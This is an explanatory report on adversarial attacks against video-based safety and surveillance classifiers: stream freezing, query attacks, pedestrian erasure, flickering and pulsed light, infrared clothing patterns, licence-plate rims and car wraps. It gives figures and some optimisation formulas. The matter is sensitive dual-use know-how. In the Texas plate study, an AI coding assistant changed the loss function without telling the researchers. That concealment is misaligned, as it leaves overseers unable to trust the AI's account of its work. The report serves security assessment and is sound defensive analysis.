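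A buyer can't tell from an AUC how many events the system would miss or how many false alarms it would raise, and the study gives neither rate. Its evidence on false alarms is a set of PSNR traces that drop often while the video slows or speeds up. Its evidence on misses is one video in which the researchers extended the freeze to cover the abnormal event, and the drop that had revealed the event disappeared.

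To hide an event by freezing the video, an attacker has to know when it will happen. A burglar knows when he will break in, but nobody can predict when an older person will fall. When the connection returns, the video speeds up, which may trigger the alarm the burglar wanted to avoid, although he may have left by then. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms does not need to time the disruption. It looks like ordinary bad Wi-Fi, so a family that gets an alert every time the connection falters may turn the alerts off, and a burglar could then break in at any time.

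In a subtler variant from the study, an attacker who can edit the stream repeats one frame in every ten, which a person watching would not notice. This lowered one detector's AUC from 0.885 to 0.831, and repeating two frames in ten lowered it to 0.819. The attacker doesn't need gradients or knowledge of which model is in use.

### Attacks that need only the model's outputs

Other researchers have dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model. In most of these black-box attacks, the attacker submits many slightly different versions of one clip and uses the changes in the model's scores to work out which alterations help. *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) shortens this search with a method called Geo-TRAP. It generates one frame of random noise, then shifts and rescales it from frame to frame, which leaves far fewer possibilities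 to explore than generating separate noise for each frame. *LocalStyleFool* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the colours and textures of selected regions to resemble those in another video, then refines the result by querying the classifier.

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no queries. The attacker runs an unrelated video through a publicly available network and extracts a map of the patterns that most influence the network. The attacker then adds this map faintly to every frame of the clip they want to disguise. The paper also measures several older attacks for comparison.

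The table shows results for I3D on clips from UCF-101. The crib monitor and the roadside crash detector both start from this network. The groups used different clips, and some trained their own copies of I3D, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Attack | Average queries, any wrong label | Success | Average queries, one chosen label | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geo-TRAP | 4,887 | 97.4% | 76,708 | 74.6% |
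| LocalStyleFool | 7,052 | 100% | 33,472 | 100% |
| PatchAttack, as measured by Tang and colleagues | 6,477 | 71% | – | – |
| Adv-watermark, as measured by Tang and colleagues | 769 | 61% | – | – |
| FeatureFool | 0 | 74% | – | – |

An attacker can hide a fall by causing any wrong label that raises no alert, but faking one requires the specific label "fall". Forcing a specific label took roughly five to sixteen times as many queries in these tests as forcing any wrong one. With only two classes, the two tasks are the same because there is only one wrong label.

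The number of queries needed varies a lot between models. Geo-TRAP needed only 521 on average to fool another network, SlowFast, on hand gestures, and it succeeded every time. Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025) report that *TenAd* needs fewer queries and succeeds more often than earlier methods because it builds the perturbation from a few simple components.

Even a few hundred queries are a serious obstacle with a live camera. Each query concerns one recorded clip, and a home monitor that returned one result every five seconds would need almost seven hours for 4,887 queries, by which time the fall would be long over. The query attacks also depend on scores, while an app may show only an alert. They are more useful to someone trying to get an altered video past a website's filter than to an intruder in a care home. The intruder could buy the same camera and run his queries on that, but he would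 still need a perturbation that also works on video he hasn't recorded.

FeatureFool comes closer to what a live attack requires, because the pattern comes from a different video and the attacker could prepare it before the event. Its success rate was between 70% and 74% on C3D and I3D across three datasets. However, Tang and colleagues name C3D and I3D both as targets and as examples of the public networks that supply the pattern, so the result may apply mainly to attackers who have guessed the right public network. The pattern is also fairly strong. The PSNR between the original and altered videos is about 29 or 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 10 brightness steps.

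*A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (Mroczek and Kepski, September 2026), the newest result, presents an attack on software that tracks points on the body and classifies their movement, as some fall monitors do. The attack makes the software put those points in the wrong place. On sports videos, this lowered the accuracy of action recognition by 6.18 to 13.86 percentage points, depending on the tracker. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 71.73% to 57.87%, but random noise alone, with the same number of queries, lowered it to 65.33%.

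The attack may use 902 queries per frame, or about 27,000 per second of video at 30 frames a second, which rules out live use in this form. As a side effect, one tracker lost the person altogether more often, with losses rising from about 5 to 16 per video. This matters for fall monitoring because the software can't classify a person's movement if it can't find them.

### What intruders have done with real cameras

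On 30 November 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of hacking about 120,000 internet-connected cameras in homes and businesses, according to Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025). The Independent's *South Korea police say 120,000 home cameras hacked for ‘sexploitation’ recordings* reports that the suspects exploited weaknesses such as simple passwords. One allegedly broke into 63,000 cameras and sold 545 videos for 35 million won, and another allegedly broke into 70,000. These two figures add up to more than the total, so more than one person probably hacked some of the cameras. Police do not think the suspects worked together, so they apparently found the same easy targets independently.

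The suspects took both live footage and recordings, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Arrests Suspects for Hacking Over 120,000 IP Cameras* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. Financial News reports that one of them edited the stolen footage before selling it. Editing a stolen copy does not change the stream a classifier receives, so the case documents watching and theft but gives no evidence of tampering with live video. The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025) describes the arrests as part of a decade-long struggle against secret filming. People who sell such videos would also gain nothing by altering the live picture, because they want genuine footage and owners who notice nothing.

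The case makes it hard to argue that outsiders rarely get into home cameras, but a password that lets an attacker watch a camera doesn't necessarily let them change the video it sends. To do that, they have to run their own software on the camera or get between the camera and the classifier. If the classifier is in the cloud and the connection is encrypted, a stolen login may not be enough for either. Similarly, anyone can watch a street camera that streams openly over the internet, but viewers can't change the stream.

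Altering a video stream is practical once an attacker is on an unprotected network. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) built a tool that inserted stop signs and red lights into the video from a test car's camera, in some cases by changing less than a tenth of the frame. The video crossed the car's internal network without encryption or proof of its source. A roadside cabinet or a care home with a similarly unprotected network could be open to the same method. However, Peri and Wool assumed that their attacker could not capture the current frame, edit it and send it on in time, so the attacker used material prepared in advance and, for the smallest insertions, the previous frame.

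### Replaying old footage

An attacker who can write to the stream could also replace the live video with yesterday's. Li and colleagues argue that this would fail in a care home, because the attacker doesn't know when or where somebody will fall and would have to replace the video from every camera for days. Staff would then see a resident in two places at once, or one who had already gone home.

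This argument works well for a building with many cameras and people watching them. It is weaker for a flat with one camera, and weaker still when the attacker chooses the moment, because a relative who is about to hurt somebody needs to replay only ten minutes of an old recording.

Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, weaken the argument further by replaying only part of the picture. Their software searches each frame for pedestrians. When it finds one, it copies the same patch of road or pavement from the most recent frame in which that spot was empty, then blends the edges. The pedestrian disappears while the surrounding traffic stays live. Because the software detects pedestrians as they appear, the attacker doesn't have to know when anyone will arrive. He also doesn't have to know which model the road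 authority uses.

The researchers, from Clemson University, tested this on 191 frames from cameras at a real junction. In the most successful configuration, the detector missed every pedestrian in 94.48% of the attacked frames. The figure was 88.96% at full high-definition resolution, and between about 71% and 75% with a different detector. Three publicly available models for spotting doctored images had little success distinguishing the altered frames from the originals. If a live system missed pedestrians in this way, the roadside equipment could signal to approaching cars that the crossing was clear.

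These results probably overstate how well the attack works. Hasan and colleagues excluded frames where they had no earlier view of the empty background. They also appear to have used the same detector to find the pedestrians and to check whether the attack had removed them, so a better detector might still find people the first one missed. The test frames were two seconds apart, so they did not check whether the patches flicker in continuous video. Finally, they assumed the attacker had access to the roadside computer or its video.

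Speed is less of an obstacle here than it was for computing perturbations live. The software took between 0.074 and 0.172 seconds per frame on a powerful data-centre processor. A camera recording 30 frames a second allows only 0.033 seconds per frame, but the roadside crash detector described earlier uses six frames a second, which allows 0.167 seconds if the attacker knows which frames it will use. The software would run more slowly on a cheap roadside computer.

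An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian or a parked car at a junction seems better off erasing them from the video than perturbing it. An empty crossing looks ordinary, and any recording made downstream of the attack will also lack the person or car, whereas a perturbed recording still shows them. Erasing loses this advantage in a bedroom, because a parent who opens the app and sees an empty crib will go and check.

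That leaves a fairly small group with a reason to perturb a home or care-home stream: people who have to hide an event they can't predict, over a long period, while others watch the picture and expect to see somebody in it. An example would be a care-home employee who wants fewer falls on the record before an inspection. But if he can change the monitor's settings, he could get much the same result by raising the alert threshold.

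## Can light aimed at the scene or the lens mislead the classifier?

An attacker who can't get into the video stream can still change what the camera records by changing the light that reaches it. Encryption and strong passwords don't prevent this, because the altered picture enters through the lens. Researchers have tried flickering room lamps, light pulses aimed at the camera, and infrared light that people can't see. Most of these attacks work best in dim light and within a few metres, so they are more practical in a bedroom than at a road junction.

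### Flickering the light in a room

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, give each video frame a slight, uniform tint. In each frame they add one number to the red value of every pixel, another to every green value and a third to every blue value. A 90-frame clip for I3D holds about 13.5 million pixel values, but the attacker chooses only 270 numbers, three per frame. A lamp can produce these changes in tint, but not the pixel-by-pixel perturbations of the previous section.

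The attack finds these numbers with full knowledge of the model, by minimising

loss = λ × (β₁ × thickness + β₂ × roughness) + misclassification loss

The misclassification loss is high while the model favours the correct label and drops to zero once a wrong label leads by a set margin. The other terms make the flicker hard to see, and the weights λ, β₁ and β₂ set their importance. If δ(t) is the offset in frame t, thickness is the average of δ(t)², which is small when the flicker is faint. Roughness is the average of

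(δ(t+1) − δ(t))² + (δ(t+1) − 2δ(t) + δ(t−1))²

The first part of the roughness measure penalises jumps between frames, and the second penalises sudden changes of direction. An offset that alternates between +10 and −10 brightness steps has a thickness of 100 and a roughness of 2,000. A slow wave that takes 90 frames to rise and fall can have the same thickness but a roughness of about 0.5. Smoothness can matter more to a viewer than faintness. In one juggling video, a smooth flicker averaging 7.45% of the brightness range was less noticeable than a jumpier one averaging 2.97%.

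The attacks were tested on clips that I3D had labelled correctly beforehand. A flicker made for one video fooled I3D every time, with an average change of 2 to 3 brightness steps out of 255. A universal flicker, which applies the same pattern to every clip, fooled it on 93% of clips but needed an average change of about 40 steps. A version that works from any starting frame, as an attack with a real lamp would require, fooled it on 83.1% with an average change of about 46 steps.

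Pony and colleagues also tested random flicker, which shows how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern. The table gives the share of clips that I3D mislabelled. The last column is for the most damaging of three kinds of random flicker.

| Largest change allowed | Computed flicker | Random flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the brightness range | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
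| 20% | 93.0% | 48.0% |

At the highest limit, random flicker alone made the classifier mislabel almost half of the clips. A failing lamp or a television in a dark room might therefore cause errors without any attacker. A buyer could test for this cheaply.

For the physical test, the researchers put a colour-changing LED bulb in a room where somebody performed actions in front of a camera. The bulb's brightness varied around roughly half its maximum, so that it could darken the scene as well as brighten it. In one version, they recorded the scene, computed a flicker for it, and then played the flicker in a similar scene with the person in a different position and different clothes. I3D labelled ironing as drawing. The label changed only after altered frames had filled the model's 90-frame window, which took 3.6 seconds at this camera's frame rate, so an attacker would have to start the flicker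 at least that long before the event.

The researchers also showed a universal flicker working in the room, but they concede people can see it. They published example videos but no success rate for either physical test, so the 83.1% applies only to flicker added by computer. They did not measure the effect of daylight. If daylight supplies four-fifths of a room's light, switching the bulb off darkens the scene by only a fifth.

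Many cameras read their sensor one row at a time, so a lamp that flickers fast enough looks steady to a person but leaves stripes in the picture. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) used such stripes to make an image classifier give a label of their choice in up to 84% of attempts. That classifier names objects in still images, and the stripes might have less effect on a model that classifies movement over several seconds.

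### What this means for the crib monitor

The crib monitor starts from I3D, the same network that Pony and colleagues fooled with flicker. Adewopo and colleagues removed its classification layer, froze part of the rest and trained new layers on their crib videos. Pony and colleagues attacked the colour-video version of I3D. Both teams used a network trained on Kinetics, but the crib paper mentions both the 400-class and the 700-class versions of that dataset, so the monitor's starting weights may differ from those of the network that was attacked.

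The match makes it plausible that flicker would disturb the features the crib model relies on, but it doesn't establish that the final label would change, or in which direction. The flicker pushed I3D away from the correct label out of 400, while the crib model has only five labels and adds layers of its own. Nobody has tested the crib model under attack. A wrong label could hide a climbing baby or raise a false alarm about a sleeping one.

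An attacker without the finished crib model would have to compute the flicker on the public model and rely on it to fool the crib model too. In tests between three other video networks, flicker computed for one network fooled another on 56% to 75% of clips at the highest limit, only 12 to 17 percentage points more than the best random flicker. The researchers could not test transfer to or from I3D because its input has a different format.

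Even the version of the crib model trained on altered clips would probably not resist flicker. Adewopo and colleagues hoped the alterations would help with lighting and other problems, but they applied the same alteration to every frame of a clip, so the model was not trained on changes that vary from frame to frame.

The roadside crash detector also starts from I3D, but a lamp would have to light a whole junction to have the same effect. The detector's use of optical flow probably wouldn't protect it. Pony and colleagues considered optical flow easier to attack than the colour frames, and chose the colour frames for that reason.

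### Pulses that spoil a merged exposure

A camera often can't record a bright window and a dark corner in one exposure. Many high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, using long exposures for the shadows and short ones for the bright areas. One common method divides each pixel value by the exposure time, so that every exposure should give the same estimate of the light in the scene, and then takes a weighted average:

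E = Σ wⱼ(Iⱼ / tⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here Iⱼ is the pixel value in exposure j, tⱼ is the exposure time and wⱼ is the weight. The method assumes that the light stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) break that assumption by aiming a pulsing lamp at the camera. A longer exposure is more likely to catch a pulse.

Suppose three exposures have equal weights and each gives a brightness estimate of 10. If a pulse raises the long exposure's estimate to 100, the average rises to 40. The software that fits the picture to a screen's range may then darken the whole frame, as if the scene had become four times as bright. The pulse may instead overexpose the long exposure so badly that the software discards it. The merged picture then depends on the short exposures, in which a dim room is almost black.

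Domeke and colleagues tested eight devices, including two home cameras but no fixed roadside camera. The home cameras stood 2 metres from the lamp in a dark room. On one, a Wyze Battery Cam Pro, 33.7% of frames under the pulses were at least 80% darker than under a steady lamp of matching brightness. The camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulses, but in none of the trials with steady light or random flashing.

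The 33.7% figure is relative to a scene lit by the steady lamp, which makes the effect look larger than it is. Compared with the dark room before any lamp was on, the pulses lowered the typical brightness by only about a fifth. The other home camera, an onn Indoor Camera, never went dark, but the contrast between a target and its background fell by 48.8% compared with steady light. HDR is not the only weak point, because strong pulses also disturbed a camera that merged no exposures, darkening more than a quarter of its frames by at least half.

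The only road device tested was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance unit with a camera, in a parked car 3 metres from the lamp. In 23% of frames, the lamp's pulses reduced the brightness of the area around a traffic cone by at least half. The unit's screen had shown a blocked path when an object was present, but during the pulses it showed no path at all. A pedestrian, however, became brighter and stood out more from the background, while glare and a dark band hid part of the road.

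The effect weakened quickly with distance. On an iPhone, the change in brightness fell by almost 80% between 2 and 8 metres, and in a simulation the attack faded sharply beyond about 10 metres. Daylight nearly cancelled the effect, with the strongest simulated lamp changing the picture's brightness by 80.2% at night but by 3.5% in the day. A traffic camera on a tall pole would therefore be a poor target, particularly from the ground, where an attacker would also have to aim upwards at an angle.

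The tests show that the pulses can damage the picture, but none included a fall detector or a crash detector, so a deployer would still have to measure how many events the classifier then misses. Domeke and colleagues suggest that camera makers design cameras to discard any exposure that doesn't match the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, this check removed every spoiled exposure and cut the typical brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. But they spoiled only the long exposure each time, and an attacker who spoiled two of the three might defeat the check.

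### Infrared light that people can't see

Many home and street cameras have a night mode. By day, a filter blocks infrared light so that colours look natural. At night, the camera moves the filter aside and lights the scene with infrared lamps around the lens. A parent can then see a grey picture of a baby sleeping in what looks like darkness.

That picture contains less information than a colour one. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* that the sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond almost equally to this infrared light, so colour disappears. Fabrics dyed different colours also reflect it similarly, so a patterned shirt may look plain white. They argue that a detector trained on such uniform pictures can fail when somebody looks different.

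One attack uses the camera's own lamps, which sit next to the lens. Retroreflective material, the kind on safety clothing, sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to the camera from almost any angle, while other materials look black. The researchers used both on clothing and searched for an arrangement of bright and dark areas that made a YOLO detector, a widely used program for finding people and objects, miss the wearer. They needed the detector's outputs but not its inner workings.

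In photographs taken from all around the wearer, the detector found 98.36% of people in ordinary clothes. The attack's success rate averaged 87.93% and rose from 76.22% at 3 metres to 96.36% at 5 metres. The detector does better at close range because the head, hands and feet are clearer. A camera over a garden may therefore be easier to fool than one in a small bedroom. Covering the wearer in bright material without a computed pattern still fooled the detector 31.52% of the time. Road workers wear reflective strips at night, so roadside cameras might miss them even when nobody is attacking the system. A road authority could easily check whether its detector finds them.

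In simulation, retraining the detector on infrared video made it easier to fool. The computed pattern fooled the standard detector 56.23% of the time and the retrained one 94.14% of the time. The retrained detector also missed about three-quarters of simulated people who were plain black all over. Its training video showed only 13 people, so a larger training set might well have produced a more robust detector.

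Projected infrared light can also make a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another if the camera has no infrared filter. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* by projecting patterns onto signs from 2 metres away. With a stationary camera, ten patterns for each kind of error succeeded 100% of the time indoors and 80% to 100% of the time outdoors. With the camera in a car moving at up to 30 km/h, the success rate was about 80% to 99%.

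These results only partly apply to fixed cameras. A fixed camera blocks the infrared light in day mode but would record it at night. Zimmer and colleagues also aligned the projector by hand with a sign that never moved. Keeping a pattern on a walking person would be far harder, let alone on someone about to fall.

Some systems use thermal cameras, which record heat instead of reflected infrared light. A reflective strip that shines in night mode may not stand out to a thermal camera, so adding a thermal camera could make evasion harder. It doesn't guarantee protection, however, because thermal detectors can also be attacked. *InfraQR* (Li et al., 2026) describes earlier attacks that fooled them with hot and cold materials, and Dela Cruz and colleagues report that newer attacks target visible and infrared cameras together.

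### What each attack demands

| Attack | Line of sight | Timing | Knowledge of the model | What a person might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering room light | The lamp must light the scene | Can loop, but must start before the event | Full, or a similar model | Visible flicker in the universal version |
| Striped light | The lamp must light the target | Depends on how the camera reads its rows | Varies | Light that looks steady |
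| Pulses at the lens | Direct line to the camera | Rough match to the exposures | None | A lamp pointing at the camera |
| Reflective clothing | The camera's lamp must reach the wearer | None | Outputs of the same or a similar detector | Little, especially in the dark |
| Infrared projection | Direct line to the target | None, but needs careful alignment | Scores from the same or a similar model | Perhaps the projector, but not the light |

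An abusive relative would find the flickering bulb the easiest to arrange, since he has access to the room and can leave a lamp there. The flicker would annoy anyone in the bedroom, but they might think the bulb was faulty. It would also appear in the live feed and in any recording. An outsider might be able to use a smart bulb. Pony and colleagues controlled theirs over Wi-Fi, so an intruder on the home network might be able to control the light even if he can't break the camera's encryption.

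Light pulses require the least knowledge, but an attacker who can hold a lamp 2 metres from a camera can usually cover the lens instead. Using the lamp doesn't require touching the camera, so it may avoid a tampering alert, but the Wyze camera's spotlight could draw attention to the attacker.

Reflective clothing suits a burglar best because he wears the pattern, doesn't have to aim anything and can prepare it at home using a similar detector. These lamps are less useful to a driver who wants to avoid a fine, because he would need one in the right place at every camera he passes.

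## Can printed patterns hide vehicles and number plates from road cameras?

A driver who wants to avoid road cameras can put an adversarial patch on his car. This is a visible printed pattern optimised to mislead a model that processes images of it. The patch needs no power and no access to the camera, and it can use strong contrast, which survives compression far better than a change of 2 brightness steps. But the driver has to choose the pattern before setting out, and each camera then records it from a different distance and angle and in different light.

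### Making a pattern that survives the road

A pattern optimised for a single photograph often fails on the next one. From far away it covers only a few pixels, from the side it looks narrower, and a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Designers therefore optimise the pattern over many views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. The software simulates how the current pattern would look in N different views, runs the model on each and averages the results:

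average loss = (1/N) × Σ loss(view k of the pattern)

As before, a low loss means that the attack succeeds, so the software changes the pattern slightly to lower the average and repeats.

Suppose one pattern has losses of 0.1 up close, 2.0 from far away and 2.1 from the side, while another has losses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. An attacker who tested only the close view would choose the first pattern. The averages are 1.4 and 0.7, so this method selects the second, which is less effective up close but works from all three views.

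An older approach fixes the pattern's appearance and searches only for the best place to put it. In *Spot Evasion Attacks*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2019) simulated spots of mud on Chinese number plates. They chose the positions using a substitute model because they assumed an attacker can't see inside a real plate reader. The spots fooled HyperLPR, a popular reader, more than 93% of the time. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list this as a digital result, with no figure for real plates on a road.

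### A frame that attacks both stages of plate reading

A plate reader works in two stages. A detector finds the plate, draws a box around it and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then crops the image to the box, and a second model reads the characters inside it (optical character recognition, or OCR). According to Kalidasu and Ganapathy, of the University of Texas at Austin, all earlier attacks targeted only one stage. They attacked both stages of fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader.

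They also wanted an attack that would be legal in Texas, so they ruled out putting anything on the plate itself. Instead, they mounted a printed poster between the plate and the car, where it shows as a patterned rim around the plate. A good detector draws its box tightly around the plate, so the cut-out passed to the OCR model contains none of the pattern. The rim therefore has to make the detector draw too large a box. The attack also succeeds if the detector misses the plate altogether.

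The loss has three parts:

loss = ½ × (detection loss + reading loss) + weight × roughness

The detection loss is minus the overlap between the detector's box and the rim's outline, divided by the detector's confidence. An overlap of 1 means the two match exactly. Suppose the rim's outer edge encloses twice the area of the plate. A tight box around the plate has an overlap of 0.5, so with a confidence of 0.9 the loss is about −0.56. A box around the whole rim has an overlap of 1, so with a confidence of 0.45 the loss is about −2.2. Training lowers the loss, which pushes the detector towards a larger box and lower confidence.

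The reading loss compares the characters the OCR model reads with a target number chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained a "disruption" rim with a random target, since any wrong reading would do, and an "impersonation" rim with a target that differed from the real number in only two characters. The reading loss gives most weight to characters that are still far from the target, so training for the impersonation rim concentrates on the two that have to change.

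Roughness, which researchers call total variation, is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has a roughness of 7, while four black pixels followed by four white ones have a roughness of 1. A distant camera blurs the first row into grey but can still record the second. When the loss included roughness, the rims developed large shapes resembling "w", "3", "M" and East Asian characters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think these shapes activate the same features that the software uses to recognise real characters.

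The views came mostly from real photographs. The researchers took 300 pictures of one car by day, in the evening and at night, using 240 for training and the other 60 to check progress. One person marked the corners of the plate in every picture, which took several hours. The software used these corners to calculate how a flat rim would look in each photograph and insert it at the right slant. When the researchers left out this perspective step, the number of correct readings in a digital test rose by 107%. Leaving out the roughness term raised it by 98.7% and made impersonation fail almost completely.

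The attack cost less than $100, including about $50 for printing but not counting the evaluation. Two AI assistants, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote all the code from high-level requests. They also suggested the perspective step and the roughness term, both already well known in computer vision. One assistant adjusted the reading loss without telling the researchers.

In this study, the assistants did most of the programming and a print shop did most of the remaining work, which counts against the argument that real attackers avoid such methods because they take too much skilled work. The study is weaker evidence about complete beginners, since the two researchers knew the literature, set the goals and knew how to test the result.

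The attack is also white-box, meaning that the driver needs the weights of the model the camera runs, though not access to the camera itself. Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed each rim for one car, one plate and one reader, and they don't claim that it would work on others. They chose not to test the attack on commercial readers or release their code, to avoid enabling real harm.

### How well the frame worked

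| Test | Fall in correct readings (disruption rim) | Readings of the chosen number (impersonation rim) |
|---|---|---|
| Best lighting | 60.0%, in full sun | 17.8%, at dusk |
| All photographs of the printed rim | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Rim inserted by computer | 72.5% | 15.9% |

The 60% is a relative fall. If the reader would normally get 80 of 100 photographs right, it would get 32 right with the rim. A driver who passed five such cameras would have about an 85% chance of at least one reading the plate correctly, assuming the five readings were independent. The rim would therefore do little to keep a whole journey out of the record, though it might help someone who worries about a single camera, such as one at a toll gate.

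Earlier attacks had higher success rates. One group used a device attached to the car to shine spots of light onto the plate, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy give its success rate for impersonation on real plates as 91.4%. But Texas law specifically mentions illuminated devices that interfere with a plate's readability. Leaving the plate untouched seems to make an attack much less effective.

To test how distance and angle affect detection, the researchers photographed the plate from about 1.5 to 15 metres away and up to 6 metres to either side, and flew a small drone at heights from 0.5 to 3.5 metres. They measured the effect with distance correlation, a statistic that ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1. Without a rim, the detector's confidence had a correlation of 0.53 with distance and 0.14 with viewing angle. Chance alone could produce about 0.13. With the disruption rim, the correlations were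 0.52 and 0.12.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy conclude that the rim's success depends very little on the camera's position. The angle results support this, but the statistic measures only whether results change with position, not the success rate at a given distance, such as 12 metres. The plate reader already did badly on distant plates, so the rim had less to disrupt there. The researchers also took their pictures from points on a measured grid, so the study has no results for a car passing a roadside camera at speed.

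For the ground-level photographs, the researchers had to switch to a larger version of the detector because the original often missed distant plates even without a rim. This allowed a small test of whether the attack transfers between detectors. In full sun, the disruption rim lowered the original detector's confidence by 31.2% and the larger one's by 22.0%. Both detectors belong to the same family, so these results are weak evidence of how the rim would affect another company's plate reader.

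At night with a camera flash, the disruption rim made number plates easier for the software to read. Correct readings rose by 35% compared with a plain plate, and the detector missed 44.3% fewer plates. A number plate is retroreflective, like safety clothing, so it shines in a flash photograph while the paper rim stays dark. The researchers had trained the rim to make the detector draw a box around it, and they think this helped the detector find the plate. Once the software had found the plate, the bright characters were easy to read.

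Real plate readers often work in similar conditions at night. Benn Jordan, the technologist whose video was mentioned earlier, took apart a Motorola plate reader made for police cars. In Coconote's transcript of the video, he describes a separate night sensor and infrared lamps. The reader takes a very short exposure in which almost everything except the plate is dark. A paper rim would probably have little effect on such a picture and might even help the device read the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy leave infrared cameras to future work.

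Gilmer and colleagues expected drivers to prefer a spray or a cover to a computed pattern. Some of these products don't work well either. A driver in Queens, New York, paid $56 for two anti-camera stickers and still got a ticket after police found the film on his plate, according to Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic*. The seller conceded that some modern cameras may still record the details.

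### What Benn Jordan tested

Jordan printed specks on transparent film, stuck the film to a novelty plate and drove it past a camera rig he had built. He tested several plate readers and detection models. According to Coconote's transcript, some patterns made the software read the wrong characters and others stopped it from registering a plate. Jordan acknowledged that driving slowly and close to the cameras made the test easy for them.

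Jordan gave no success rate. He said many patterns worked and some didn't, and the video shows no test on a Flock camera. Some reports overstate the test's results. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes the patterns as invisible, but in the transcript Jordan compares the printed specks to mud and presents an invisible pattern as the goal of a later model. Hackaday more cautiously describes the sticker as leaving the plate readable to a person.

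Jordan also suggested that a pattern on the plate holder alone might stop the software from detecting the plate. The Texas rim is nearly a test of this idea. In photographs of the printed rim, the disruption version lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 17.8%, so it garbled readings more than it hid the plate.

Another designer, Max Harari, reports a much larger effect for a frame called Scarecrow: the detector's confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.00, according to The Blaze's *This new tech defeats license plate cameras 'ethically and legally'*. Harari has not tried the frame on a Flock camera, though he expects it to work across different hardware and models. The article also lists effects such as rotation, blur and changes in brightness as tactics that disrupt cameras. These look more like the simulated views from the first step of this kind of attack, and a fall to exactly zero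 is more plausible in a simulation than with a printed frame at dusk.

### The wrapped Toyota

Bill Swearingen, who designs the noRecognition patterns, tried to hide the whole car. In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, he drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in patterned vinyl past a Flock camera. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* reports that the camera recorded the Yaris but that the software apparently didn't classify it as a car. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests beforehand.

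The wrap works at an earlier step than a plate pattern. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech news report, explains that if the software draws no box around the car, the database gets no searchable entry. This holds only for systems that look for a vehicle first. The plate reader in the Texas study searches the picture directly for plates, so a wrap that left the plate bare might not affect it.

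We can't determine from the millions of earlier tests how often the wrap works on the road, and the public demonstration was a single test. A wrap that worked on only half of all passes would have a 50% chance of succeeding in one test, and even one that worked on one pass in 20 would have a 5% chance. According to Centrum.cz, the project had released no independent audit, raw logs or complete video of the demonstration.

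A more informative test came from Donut Media, a car channel that worked with Swearingen on the Yaris. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages:

- With no wrap, the camera's software was more than 90% confident that it was seeing a vehicle.
- With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect.
- With the side windows covered as well, the camera failed to trigger.

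Swearingen's explanation is that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. If so, the wrap only had to lower that confidence modestly, rather than make the car unrecognisable. The pattern on the body alone didn't lower it enough. Carscoops suggests that the software also uses details such as the wheels and the car's heat. It is unclear whether this was the same drive as the one at Def Con, and the article doesn't give the number of passes at each stage.

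A driver also has to know which model the pattern needs to fool. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tested, but a pattern that beats one often fails on others. He is still looking for one that works on many. Centrum.cz reports that he has tested against eleven models and that no single pattern reliably fools them all. On an ordinary trip, a driver may pass cameras from several companies, any of which could change its software overnight. If the new software defeated the pattern, the driver would have to pay for a new wrap.

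The demonstrations show that a printed pattern can sometimes affect a commercial camera, which the Texas study didn't attempt, but not that a driver could rely on such a pattern. Witnesses would also easily remember a car with this wrap, so it would be a poor way to avoid being identified after a crime.

### Make, model and colour

A driver who hides only his plate can still be identified by other features of the vehicle. According to Flock's product page, as quoted by Motor1, the details its cameras record include make, colour and body type. Carscoops also mentions damage, roof racks and decals. If the software misreads one character of a plate, an investigator could still search for the other characters together with "red" and "Toyota". A simple comparison with the vehicle register would also expose an impersonation attack if the borrowed number belonged to a van and the camera had recorded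 a small hatchback.

Vehicle recognition is usually a classification task, in which software chooses the most likely make and model from a long list. A patch can fool such a classifier without hiding the car, by raising the score of one wrong label above that of the right one. This may be fairly easy for two small hatchbacks with similar lights and outlines. But the driver gains little if the software labels his red Toyota as a red Honda of the same shape, because a search by colour and body type would still find it. To evade such searches, he would need a pattern that misled several classifiers at once, each of which may use different parts of the car.

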